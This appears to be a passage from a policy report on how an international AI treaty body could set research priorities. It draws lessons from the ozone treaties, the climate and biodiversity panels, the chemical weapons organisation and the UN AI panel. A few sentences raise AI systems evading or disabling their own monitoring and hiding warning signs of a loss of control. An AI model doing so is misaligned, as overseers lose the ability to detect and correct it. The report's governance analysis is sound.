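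Some of the budget should also be available for threats that nobody has listed. For the same reason, WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research in 2018. The name stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. Scientists cannot develop a vaccine for an unknown virus, but they can prepare adaptable platforms like those used against COVID-19.

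For AI, a similar reserve could pay for a team that can build a new test within weeks, secure computing facilities where outsiders can examine an unfamiliar model, and contracts with laboratories that agree in advance to drop other work in an emergency. None of these would score well in a survey that asks how much a research area would reduce a known harm. The rest of the reserve could stay unspent until a horizon scan or an incident revealed a threat.

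Nobody can calculate the ideal size of such a reserve, because that would require knowing the probability and severity of threats that no one has thought of. Its cost is easier to judge. If a body with $100 million holds back $10 million, it gives up the $10 million project ranked lowest among those it would have funded. Rankings near the cut-off are so uncertain that this project may be no better than the next one on the list, so a modest reserve is probably worth its cost.

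## What existing treaties do about research priorities

Several treaties bring scientists together to identify research gaps, but no established treaty appears to rank research topics by numerical scores or keep a research reserve for threats that nobody has listed. The closest precedent for AI is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, because it committed states to study a hazard before they agreed to limit its causes.

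### A treaty that began with research

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. States adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, before anyone had published firm observations of ozone loss. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024), the convention calls for cooperation on research, monitoring and data exchange but does not require states to use less of the gases. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 introduced binding cuts.

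Article 3 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) commits the parties to research on seven subjects, including the chemistry of the ozone layer, effects on health and climate, substitutes for the harmful gases, and "related socio-economic matters". The duty is loose because parties cooperate "as appropriate" and the article sets no minimum spending. Article 6 makes the Conference of the Parties responsible for adopting research programmes.

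The first annex turns these subjects into more specific questions, such as how ultraviolet radiation affects fisheries and how exposure relates to different skin cancers. It also covers developing and calibrating instruments. The drafters did not rank any of this. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* states that its suspect chemicals are "not listed in order of priority".

The research topics are easier to change than the rest of the treaty because they are in an annex. An amendment to the convention itself binds only the states that formally accept it, whereas a change to an annex binds every party that has not objected within six months. Parties can adopt either kind of change by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. Annexes may contain only scientific, technical and administrative matters, so parties cannot use this procedure to add a new political obligation.

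An AI treaty could put its research agenda in a similar annex, but would need shorter deadlines. Under the ozone rules, the secretariat must circulate a proposed change six months before the meeting where the parties vote on it. The parties then have another six months to object, so even an uncontroversial new topic would take a year to become official.

### The Ozone Research Managers

In 1989 the parties gave the job of finding research gaps to a separate group, the Ozone Research Managers. Experts from governments and research institutes review national and international programmes and recommend how to fill the gaps they find. The group has met about once every three years since 1991 and held its twelfth meeting in April 2024.

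The World Meteorological Organization's *Report of Part I of the Twelfth Meeting* (2024) shows how these meetings work. Countries submit reports on their own research. Over three days in Geneva, specialists described the state of the ozone layer, the satellites and ground stations that observe it, and the problems they expected. Participants then discussed five topics: research needs, observations, gaps in the monitoring of controlled gases, data archiving, and training and equipment for poorer countries. One or two rapporteurs for each topic led the drafting of recommendations, which the meeting adopted.

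Many of the recommendations are specific enough for a laboratory to act on. For example, ozone in the lower stratosphere has not yet clearly recovered, and nobody understands why, so the managers recommended better models of how air moves there. They also recommended comparing the emissions that countries report with estimates from air measurements, because the two disagree for several gases. But they did not rank the research needs, so their recommendations offer little help to a government choosing a single project to fund.

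The Conference of the Parties did little to narrow the list. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/1*, adopted in 2024, it "encouraged" parties to carry out the recommendations and to give priority to four areas: research and observation, monitoring capacity, data management, and support for developing countries. These cover almost everything the managers had discussed. Such a list would appeal to diplomats because it excludes no country's favourite project.

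In practice, national governments and space agencies decide which research gets done, since they pay for most of it. Several satellite instruments that measure gases at different heights are near or past the end of their design lives. WMO's report warns that without these instruments scientists will lose global, height-by-height measurements of many gases. The ozone treaty's experts could point out the coming gap but had no authority to order a new satellite. One possible replacement was competing for a place in the European Space Agency's programme in 2024.

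The ozone layer has been recovering since about 2000, although scientists do not expect full recovery before the second half of the century. This is a success for the treaties and the research behind them, but it is much weaker evidence for the managers' method of setting priorities, because national agencies might have chosen similar projects without the managers' advice.

### What the ozone parties paid for

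The convention has a tiny research fund, which parties set up in 2003 to help developing countries and countries moving from planned to market economies observe the ozone layer. Contributions are voluntary. The Ozone Secretariat's *General Trust Fund for Financing Activities on Research and Systematic Observations* (2024) reports total income of $908,334 by October 2024, or about $42,000 a year. The convention's ordinary budget for 2025 alone was slightly larger, at $911,910. Norway had given the most, about $143,000. The United States, China and Japan were not listed as contributors.

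A committee of experts assesses proposals and normally limits each to $50,000. At the end of 2023 the secretariat invited applications, and countries submitted 15 projects worth $4.7 million. Mozambique asked for $4 million to restore its measurement network, and the committee turned the proposal down. The other 14 projects would still have cost more than twice the $308,453 available.

With so little money, the fund has mostly paid for training and for "intercomparisons", in which scientists bring instruments from several countries together and check them against a reference. One in Egypt in 2004 cost the fund $16,950. Such work is easy to overlook beside more exciting questions, but a badly calibrated instrument can show a trend that does not exist. AI safety institutes need comparisons too. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, they have to find out whether the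 model, the prompts or the scoring caused the difference. A small fund could pay for regular comparisons.

Monitoring stations cost far more, and the parties funded them only after 2018, when scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas whose production should have ended. The scientists traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. But large parts of the world had no stations that could have detected a similar violation.

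The parties asked the research managers to examine this gap, and the managers added it to their usual topics at their next meeting, held in 2020 and 2021. Their 2024 meeting again recommended more monitoring in poorly covered regions, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/1* took up that recommendation later that year. In November 2025 the parties asked the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund to consider paying for trial stations. This much larger fund mainly helps developing countries pay to replace harmful gases.

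In June 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects, about ten times the research trust fund's income over two decades. It added $1.8 million to run three other stations that the trust fund is to help establish. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) limits the money to projects in regions that the trust fund's scientific committee has identified. A country must also commit to making its data openly available, and must return the equipment if the station closes.

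This arrangement is worth copying. Scientists identify where a station would be most useful, a body with substantial funds makes the grant, and the grant's conditions protect the benefit to everyone else. For AI, the equivalent might be a secure test facility whose host country loses its funding if it refuses to admit outside researchers.

This timetable is too slow to copy. Requests for money to prepare the three pilots are due at the executive committee's 102nd meeting. The committee has been meeting twice a year, so the 102nd meeting would probably be in mid-2028, ten years after scientists reported the problem.

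Even the larger fund receives less than its experts estimate it needs. The protocol's technical panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, allAfrica later reported, of which $335 million was carried over from earlier years. The total is 41% to 57% of the estimate. An AI treaty body should therefore ask its experts what they would drop if they had half the budget, since a ranking is most useful when there is not enough money for everything.

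### The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels

The Montreal Protocol separates the assessment of evidence from the research managers' work on gaps. Its three assessment panels cover atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology and economics. Each panel publishes a major report every four years and answers questions from the parties in between. At their 2023 meeting, the parties discussed the focus of the major reports and decided who would sit on the panels, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

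Some of the same people work on both processes. In 2024, two co-chairs of the scientific panel led the research managers' discussion of research needs, and a third was its rapporteur. This overlap makes questions that an assessment leaves unanswered likely to reach the research agenda. It also gives a few scientists a lot of influence over both, so an AI treaty body might allow some overlap but not let the same people lead both tasks.

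A dispute in 2024 shows what can happen when the panels' findings point to a particular state. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The scientific panel used air measurements to estimate global emissions at about 13,900 tonnes a year. The technology panel used information about factories and estimated between 1,470 and 3,540 tonnes. The first estimate was four to nine times the second, and uncertainty in the air measurements could not explain the difference.

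The scientific panel attributed about 20–50% of the gap between reported and measured emissions to unreported emissions from China. The United States and Canada proposed a decision that mentioned eastern China and asked the parties concerned to investigate. China objected that this made a global issue "the problem of one party" and called the proposal unscientific and disrespectful. China wanted more research on global emissions and new guidelines for reporting them.

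After six meetings of a negotiating group, the parties adopted a compromise. It invites "relevant parties" to monitor HFC-23 and study its sources, encourages research into the mismatch, and asks the two panels to update their reports. Most of the new tasks for states are voluntary. Still, because the panels had published both estimates, negotiators could not hide the disagreement, even though they could weaken the response. A treaty body for AI should likewise publish conflicting estimates before negotiations begin. If it waited for one agreed number, the state with the most to lose could delay publication.

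### Climate, biodiversity and chemicals

Other environmental and disarmament agreements divide the work differently. None of the four bodies in the table has a large research budget of its own.

| Agreement or panel | Who identifies gaps | Who sets priorities | Who pays for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention (1992) | Scientists in the IPCC and in global research and observation programmes | Mostly those programmes and national funders | National funders |
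| Biodiversity panel, IPBES (2012) | Authors of its assessments | Its member states may do so, but funders decide | National and private funders |
| Panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (2025) | The panel's experts | Its member states choose what it will assess | Outside funders |
| Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons organisation | Independent experts | The Director-General asks questions, and states decide what to do about the advice | Mostly member states |

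Article 5 of the United Nations climate convention commits its parties to support international research and observation, particularly in developing countries. Article 9 creates a scientific advisory body open to every party. Its members represent governments, so it works more like a negotiating forum than a panel of scientists. The body holds a regular research dialogue at which scientists present new findings and gaps, but it does not award grants.

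Climate observers have gone further than the ozone managers in deciding what to measure. The Global Climate Observing System keeps a list of "essential climate variables", such as sea level and soil moisture, and reports to the UN climate convention on how well the world observes them. An AI treaty body could draw up a similar short list, perhaps including the largest training runs, serious incidents and the success rate of attempts to remove safeguards. States could see every year which items nobody was measuring properly.

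The main scientific assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which is older than the convention and does no research of its own. Scientists write the reports, and governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line while the scientists check that every change still fits the evidence. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to reject the summary later, but it also lets governments remove awkward material. In 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the report on reducing emissions, although the full report kept the analysis.

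Climate negotiators have also steered research by asking a question. In 2015 they invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which few studies had examined in detail. Researchers produced many new studies in time for the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not agree to "welcome" the finished report, but the research had already been done. For a treaty body with little money, asking a clear question with a deadline may be one of the cheapest ways to set research priorities.

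The biodiversity panel, IPBES, has the most explicit mandate. Governments founded it in 2012 to identify and prioritise the scientific information that policymakers need, and to encourage others to produce it. It is not allowed to carry out new research. Its 2019 global assessment included a table of knowledge gaps, such as missing species inventories and weak data on how policies work. Member states approved the assessment's summary but not this table, so it appeared only as a draft appendix to the summary. Funders could still use it, but without knowing which gaps governments considered most urgent.

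In June 2025 governments founded a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. It is supposed to do horizon scanning, identify gaps in research, assess evidence and help countries build scientific capacity. The panel is too new to judge whether its horizon scanning leads to earlier research, but its mandate shows that governments will accept this kind of work for a hazard that involves powerful companies.

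The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent from arms control. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts advises the Director-General of the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention. When a subject needs closer study, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group. Past groups have studied the analysis of toxins and methods for investigating attacks. This is more flexible than waiting for the next major assessment, because a group can recruit specialists in the subject and then disband.

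In 2025 one of these groups began work on AI. A 2022 experiment had already shown one danger. Researchers changed software that searched for new medicines so that it favoured toxicity instead of avoiding it, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Nobody made the molecules, and designing a poison is only one step towards a weapon. AI may also help inspectors, for example by finding suspicious patterns in trade data. The board can advise the OPCW on such uses and on what remains unknown, but it could not set priorities for AI safety as a whole because its remit is chemical weapons.

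### How far the analogy with AI holds

Ozone scientists had time that AI researchers may not have. A molecule of CFC-11 behaves as it did in 1990, so old measurements remain useful. The world's longest series of ozone measurements, from Arosa and Davos in Switzerland, covers about a century and becomes more useful every year. But a test of an AI model may become unreliable as soon as a new model learns to recognise it. Frontier AI also changes so quickly that an agenda revised every three years, like that of the ozone research managers, would usually be out of date.

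A treaty body for AI could keep assessment separate from agenda-setting but would have to do both much faster. The OPCW's temporary groups seem a better model for urgent questions than reports every four years. Long-term measurement would still be worthwhile for things that do not depend on one generation of models, such as the number of incidents or data centres' electricity use.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Wind carries gases across borders, so stations in South Korea and Japan could help trace the CFC-11 emissions without anyone entering a Chinese factory. AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so verification research would have to find another way to detect violations without entering the facilities.

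The Vienna Convention requires a body that receives confidential commercial information to combine it with other data before passing it on to all parties. This works when many companies contribute to a total. If only three companies train frontier models and the treaty body publishes their combined compute, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum for its two rivals. With two companies, each would learn the other's figure. The open-data rule for the new monitoring stations would be even harder to apply to AI, since a full description of how a model fails can help an attacker.

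The OPCW has more relevant experience. Its inspectors enter chemical plants under "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover equipment or otherwise limit what inspectors see, as long as it answers their concerns another way. An AI treaty could let researchers study a model in a secure room and publish their conclusions without the details. Other scientists would then find it harder to check the work, so the treaty body would need to give a second team the same access.

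Private companies made CFCs, as they now make AI models, but any well-equipped laboratory could obtain the gases and study how they reacted with ozone. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a closed AI model only if its owner lets them, and the owner can withdraw permission. A research agenda for AI would therefore need a legal right of access, which the ozone research managers never had to request.

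The ozone treaties draw on industry's knowledge through a technology panel, whose 21 members come from government, industry, universities and the military. Engineers who design refrigerators know which substitutes work, and companies that sell the substitutes may gain from stricter rules. AI developers would similarly know a lot about the cost of safeguards, but they have less to gain from a finding that nobody should build their next model. A treaty body should therefore take their technical advice but not let them rank the research that could lead to such a finding.

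Disagreement about the dangers of AI doesn't rule out a comparison with ozone, because the danger from CFCs was also disputed when states adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985. Everyone now accepts that CFCs destroy ozone, but many governments and companies did not then accept that the danger justified limits. Those governments could still sign the convention because it mainly called for research. Two months later British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and within two and a half years of the convention states had negotiated the Montreal Protocol.

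States that disagree about whether AI threatens civilization could take a similar first step by jointly studying whether models evade monitoring or help people make weapons. But the ozone dispute was easier to settle, because instruments could measure the thinning layer long before the damage became catastrophic. Some AI researchers expect warning signs before a loss of control, while others think a capable system might hide them. No measurement agreed today would convince both groups. The HFC-23 dispute suggests that governments can still argue about who is responsible even when they have good measurements.

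A research-only treaty also delays limits on AI. If the largest AI training runs keep growing at the recent rate, they would use 32 times as much compute after two and a half years, the interval between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The Vienna Convention required parties to control harmful activities if research found them likely to damage the ozone layer, but did not define what finding would be enough. States that begin with research on AI should define this at the start, for example by agreeing to open talks on limits within 60 days if two independent laboratories show that a model can disable its own monitoring.

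## Who should decide the priorities

States that agreed to study AI together before limiting it would still have to decide who picks the research questions. Scientists, governments, the public and AI developers each have a serious claim to that role. They could agree on every fact and still choose different questions, because they care about different things.

### Scientists

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, made the classic case for leaving the choice to scientists. It has four steps:

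1. Nobody can predict which line of research will succeed or what use its results will have.
2. The people who work in a field are best placed to see its next promising step, and no central office can know everything that they know between them.
3. Scientists who can see each other's results adjust their own work to them, so they coordinate without a plan.
4. A central authority that replaced their choices with its own would therefore slow science down.

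Polanyi illustrates this kind of coordination with a giant jigsaw puzzle. The group makes no progress if each helper takes a few pieces home, but if everyone works at the same table, each helper can see which gaps have opened up as the others place their pieces. He also recalls his own failure to predict how a theory would be used. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell had to answer a question on BBC radio about the practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic explosion came a few months later.

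A treaty body can object that it needs a different sort of science. The philosopher Márta Fehér points out that Polanyi's free enterprise is pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, while applied science aims at useful knowledge. Research on detecting hidden training runs is applied, and its value depends on what inspectors need. Coordination without a plan also requires researchers to see each other's work, and AI companies keep much of theirs private. Researchers who choose freely may also crowd into the same methods, as most safety researchers do with automated metrics, perhaps because such scores are easy to produce and publish.

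Defenders of Polanyi can reply that practical goals often depend on results nobody commissioned. Theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but a breakthrough in that area might change every project ranked above it. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, suggests taking Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but moderating his conclusions. A treaty body could do this by reserving part of its budget for projects that researchers propose and their peers judge.

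Polanyi's argument is less helpful to an expert committee, because forty eminent scientists who rank topics for everyone else are also a central authority. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension between Polanyi's picture of science as a traditional community and as an intellectual marketplace. Researchers in a marketplace each choose their own problem, while those in a traditional community defer to the judgement of established colleagues. Anyone who wants to "let scientists decide" has to say which of these two arrangements they mean.

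### States

One argument for letting states decide the priorities is that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and those states pay for the bodies it creates. Their companies and citizens also bear the burden of any limits, and only governments can commit a country to a judgment about how much burden to accept for how much safety. Governments that had no part in setting the questions may also ignore the results. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments can become irrelevant to them. He adds that too much government involvement can ruin a panel's scientific credibility.

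States may want some questions to stay unanswered. A government with a secret training run would want research on detecting such runs near the bottom of the list, and its diplomats could give respectable reasons for putting it there. Many governments also don't represent their own people, and elected ones often look no further than the next election, though continuity concerns people who will live long after it.

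Supporters of a role for states can answer that the role can be limited. During the UN negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Independent experts would write the annual report, and an elected council of 40 states would review it. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. Morse and colleagues modelled the council partly on the governing bodies for nuclear energy and civil aviation, which have 35 and 36 member states.

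If all 40 states voted, changing a sentence would take 27 votes. A government embarrassed by a finding could record its objection but could not delete the finding alone. But the council would also have to approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could hold up the whole text. A treaty could prevent this by setting a deadline, after which the experts would publish their version whatever the council had decided.

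### The public

Scientists and governments may not choose the priorities that other people would want. The philosopher Philip Kitcher addressed this problem in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) by proposing an ideal called well-ordered science.

Kitcher argues that the importance of a question depends on what people want to know or do. Research affects everyone, so everyone's wishes should count, including those of people who neither do research nor pay for it. But a simple vote would record people's current wishes, and many voters don't know what research could achieve or what strangers need. Kitcher therefore imagines representatives of different outlooks who learn from experts, listen to each other and revise their wishes before choosing a research agenda. He calls science well ordered if its agenda matches the one they would choose.

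Nobody can hold this conversation on behalf of eight billion people, so an official could defend almost any list as the one an informed public would have wanted. The experts who inform the representatives would also greatly influence them, since people who heard mainly about extinction would probably choose different priorities from people who heard mainly about discrimination.

Kitcher can reply that an ideal is still useful if real procedures can come closer to it. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, shows how such a procedure might work. It sets up a partnership for a single health problem, such as asthma. Patients, carers and clinicians send in questions, and the organisers remove those that studies have already answered. Participants shorten the list in a survey. At a final workshop, patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important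 questions. Drug companies do not take part in the choice.

These partnerships set different priorities from those that researchers and companies had been choosing. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in the partnerships' priorities with those in registered trials. Drugs made up less than a fifth of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted researchers to study, but more than four-fifths of those in commercial trials. The comparison doesn't show that patients' health would improve if researchers followed the partnerships' lists.

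The method would be harder to use for AI because nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over it, whereas a patient with asthma knows things about the illness that her doctor does not. Nor can anyone consult future generations. A randomly selected assembly of citizens could still say how much a project's benefits for poor countries should count compared with its effect on the worst risks, since scientific training does not make anyone better at answering that question. The assembly could not usefully say whether interpretability is more promising than unlearning.

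### AI developers

There is a fair argument for including developers. They have the models and usually see new failures first. Anyone who ranks research without knowing what current models can do will waste money on solved problems and overlook new ones, and outsiders often cannot learn this unless developers share it. Developers will also have to put many of the results into practice. Morse and colleagues write that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", and think these professionals may share more of it if a panel consults them at regular intervals.

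A company that helps rank research can lower the priority of a study that might show its next model is too dangerous to build. Its engineers could, without lying, call the study premature or naive, and few outsiders would know enough to contradict them.

Business groups have already tried to shape the UN panel's work. During the negotiations, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for a clear statement that the panel would only summarise existing research, not conduct its own (ICC, 2025). The final mandate does limit the panel to existing research. Governments may have had their own reasons for this limit, but it suits AI companies because it prevents the panel from testing their models.

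Developers can contribute knowledge without having a vote. Morse and colleagues would bar current employees and well-paid consultants of AI companies from the main expert committee. An industry council would advise the committee, and up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group of 15 to 20. United Nations University likewise recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector insights without compromising the panels' integrity. Companies seem unlikely to reveal much to a body that gave them no vote, so a treaty would probably have to require them to share certain facts, such as internal safety test results.

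### What weights do

People who disagree about values can still use the same scores if they weight them differently. Suppose a treaty body scores two projects from 0 to 100 on how much they reduce the worst risks and on how widely their benefits spread. Project A, a method for detecting hidden training runs, scores 80 on risk reduction but 30 on breadth of benefit, because only a few states have inspectors who could use it. Project B, which trains and equips people in 50 countries to test AI models, scores 50 on risk reduction and 80 on breadth.

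| Weight on risk reduction | Weight on breadth | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 70 | 56 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 61.25 | 61.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 68 |

Both projects have the same scores in every row, and only the weights change. Project A ranks first when risk reduction has more than 62.5% of the weight, and B ranks first when it has less. Equal weights favour B by ten points, so they are not neutral here.

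A treaty body that lets several groups set weights should use the median, because one group can shift an average by exaggerating. Suppose that scientists, states, citizens and developers propose weights on risk reduction of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.65, so project A wins. If the states prefer project B, they can claim to want a weight of zero, which lowers the average to 0.55 and makes B win. The median is 0.7 in both cases, so the exaggeration would not change the result. The body should also fix the weights before it scores any projects, because once the scores are known, anyone can work out which weight would make their preferred project win.

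A single set of weights also obscures which groups favored which priorities. The body could publish each group's weights and the ranking they would produce. A project that ranks near the top under every group's weights is a safe choice even if the groups never agree on the weights.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence and does not rank research projects, but the dispute over it involves all four groups. Under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the work to 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work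 for the UN.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one in 65 got a place. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates together. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly.

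The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by adopting a resolution without a vote. News reports often say that states approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, but that vote, on 12 February 2026, was only on the list of members. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, so the result shows wide but not unanimous support.

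The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact* adds that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

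The point about regulation applies better to a future treaty body, since the panel cannot regulate anything. The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable in principle, but members from China and Russia hold only three of the 40 seats. The complaint about selection has more substance, because the UN has published its criteria and named the reviewers but has not publicly explained how they got from 2,600 candidates to 40. The British representative also urged the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.

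Governments had also disagreed about how much influence to keep for themselves. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a loose channel for guiding the panel's administration and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel that might allow government influence. When states adopted the resolution, the speaker for the developing countries stressed sovereignty and the European Union's speaker stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Governments agreed more easily that big technology companies should not have undue influence. The resolution was vague, and the panel's chairs had to work out the panel's rules of procedure.

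### Votes and vetoes

The resolution does not say how the panel should decide when members disagree. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) gives the EU's own AI panel clearer instructions. Members adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, and those rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. But the secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them.

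Majority voting has a flaw that matters for rankings, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal blocs have to choose one of three topics:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Verification | Alignment | Resilience |
| Bloc 2 | Alignment | Resilience | Verification |
| Bloc 3 | Resilience | Verification | Alignment |

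If two of three blocs prefer verification to alignment, two prefer alignment to resilience, and two prefer resilience to verification, the chair can choose the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between verification and alignment, verification wins but then loses to resilience. If the first vote is between alignment and resilience, alignment wins but then loses to verification. Having experts score every topic separately and in private avoids this problem, which is a good reason to rank by scores and use votes only to approve the whole list.

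Deciding by consensus protects minorities but lets one member block a decision. States usually want a veto so that nobody can impose a duty on them. A veto makes sense for a limit on AI training but less sense for a research topic, because a state that dislikes a question loses little when scientists elsewhere study it. A treaty could require researchers to get a state's consent before entering its data centres, but give that state no veto over the topic.

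A powerful country has a kind of veto because it can refuse to take part. Without American cooperation, for example, a treaty body could rank priorities very well but lack access to many of the models it wanted to study. Morse and colleagues would make it a norm to include the leading AI countries on their council, because leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility and legitimacy. Those countries would then have more influence over the agenda than their populations alone would justify.

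### Regional balance

Europe has about three times as many seats on the UN panel as its share of the world's population would give it. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) counted 12 Europeans, including the members from Russia and Türkiye, but missed the British member. The table compares the number of members of each nationality on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page with the number there would be if the 40 seats were allocated by population.

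| Region | Members | Seats by population |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Russia and Türkiye | 13 | 4 |
| Rest of Asia | 11 | 23 |
| Africa | 8 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 2 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 |

Nationality is an imperfect guide to a member's experience. The Egyptian, Senegalese and Nigerian members work at universities in Switzerland, the United States and Canada, and the Ethiopian member leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. They may know a lot about their home countries' needs, but a body that wants people who have run a test laboratory on a small budget, or dealt with AI fraud in a country with few specialists, should ask for that experience directly.

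Most states depend on AI systems they cannot inspect, as the United Nations panel reports. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran's said that developing countries must be heard. In the invented example, developing countries would probably give breadth more weight and so prefer project B. Regional balance therefore matters most in the group that sets the weights. It matters less among the specialists who judge whether a chip meter will work, although a project's local obstacles may be obvious only to people who live in the area.

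### Conflicts of interest

Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel's membership page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel can have at most two members per affiliation, but there is no limit on the number from the industry as a whole. The European Union (2025) is stricter, since the experts on its panel should be independent of any AI provider.

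Employment by a government raises similar concerns. Ukraine abstained in the vote, citing the links of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Neznamov directs work on "human-centric AI" at Sberbank. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but a member may favour an employer's interests without being told to.

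Even a competent panel can lose its influence if people suspect it of bias, as the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel's report gives the public too little information to judge its members' impartiality, though they do not accuse any member of bias. The report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each donation, and it contains no declarations of members' interests.

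Tucker and colleagues compare how three organizations handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend combining public declarations with a committee that can make members withdraw from a decision. This seems right for a treaty body that ranks projects, because its rankings could move millions of dollars towards a member's own laboratory. If the body only published declarations, readers would know about the conflict but the member could still vote.

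Funding and staffing can also bias a panel. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link a government's donation to a particular finding. They also worry that the panel's secretariat sits in the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and preferred to draw on several UN bodies, but the office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. The staff who help with drafting also answer to the panel on content.

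Tucker and colleagues disclose an interest of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take both facts into account, and could do the same for the panel's members if the members' declarations were public.

### Secrecy

A list of research gaps can be sensitive. If a treaty body announced that inspectors cannot detect a training run split between four sites, a cheating state would know how to evade them. The UN panel avoids some of this problem because its mandate excludes military AI, but a body concerned with catastrophic risk could not leave military systems out.

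A secret ranking would be easy to manipulate. A chair could move a friend's project up the list and refuse to explain why. The body could publish the general topic and budget of every project, including the secret ones, and let reviewers from rival states check the details in a secure room. It could also set a date for releasing each file, so outsiders could eventually judge whether secrecy had been necessary.

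Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. But a scientist from an authoritarian country may risk her career by ranking a topic that her government dislikes. A treaty body could therefore publish the experts' arguments and scores without names. Governments should vote in public, because citizens need to know what their governments supported.

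### Whether science and politics can be kept apart

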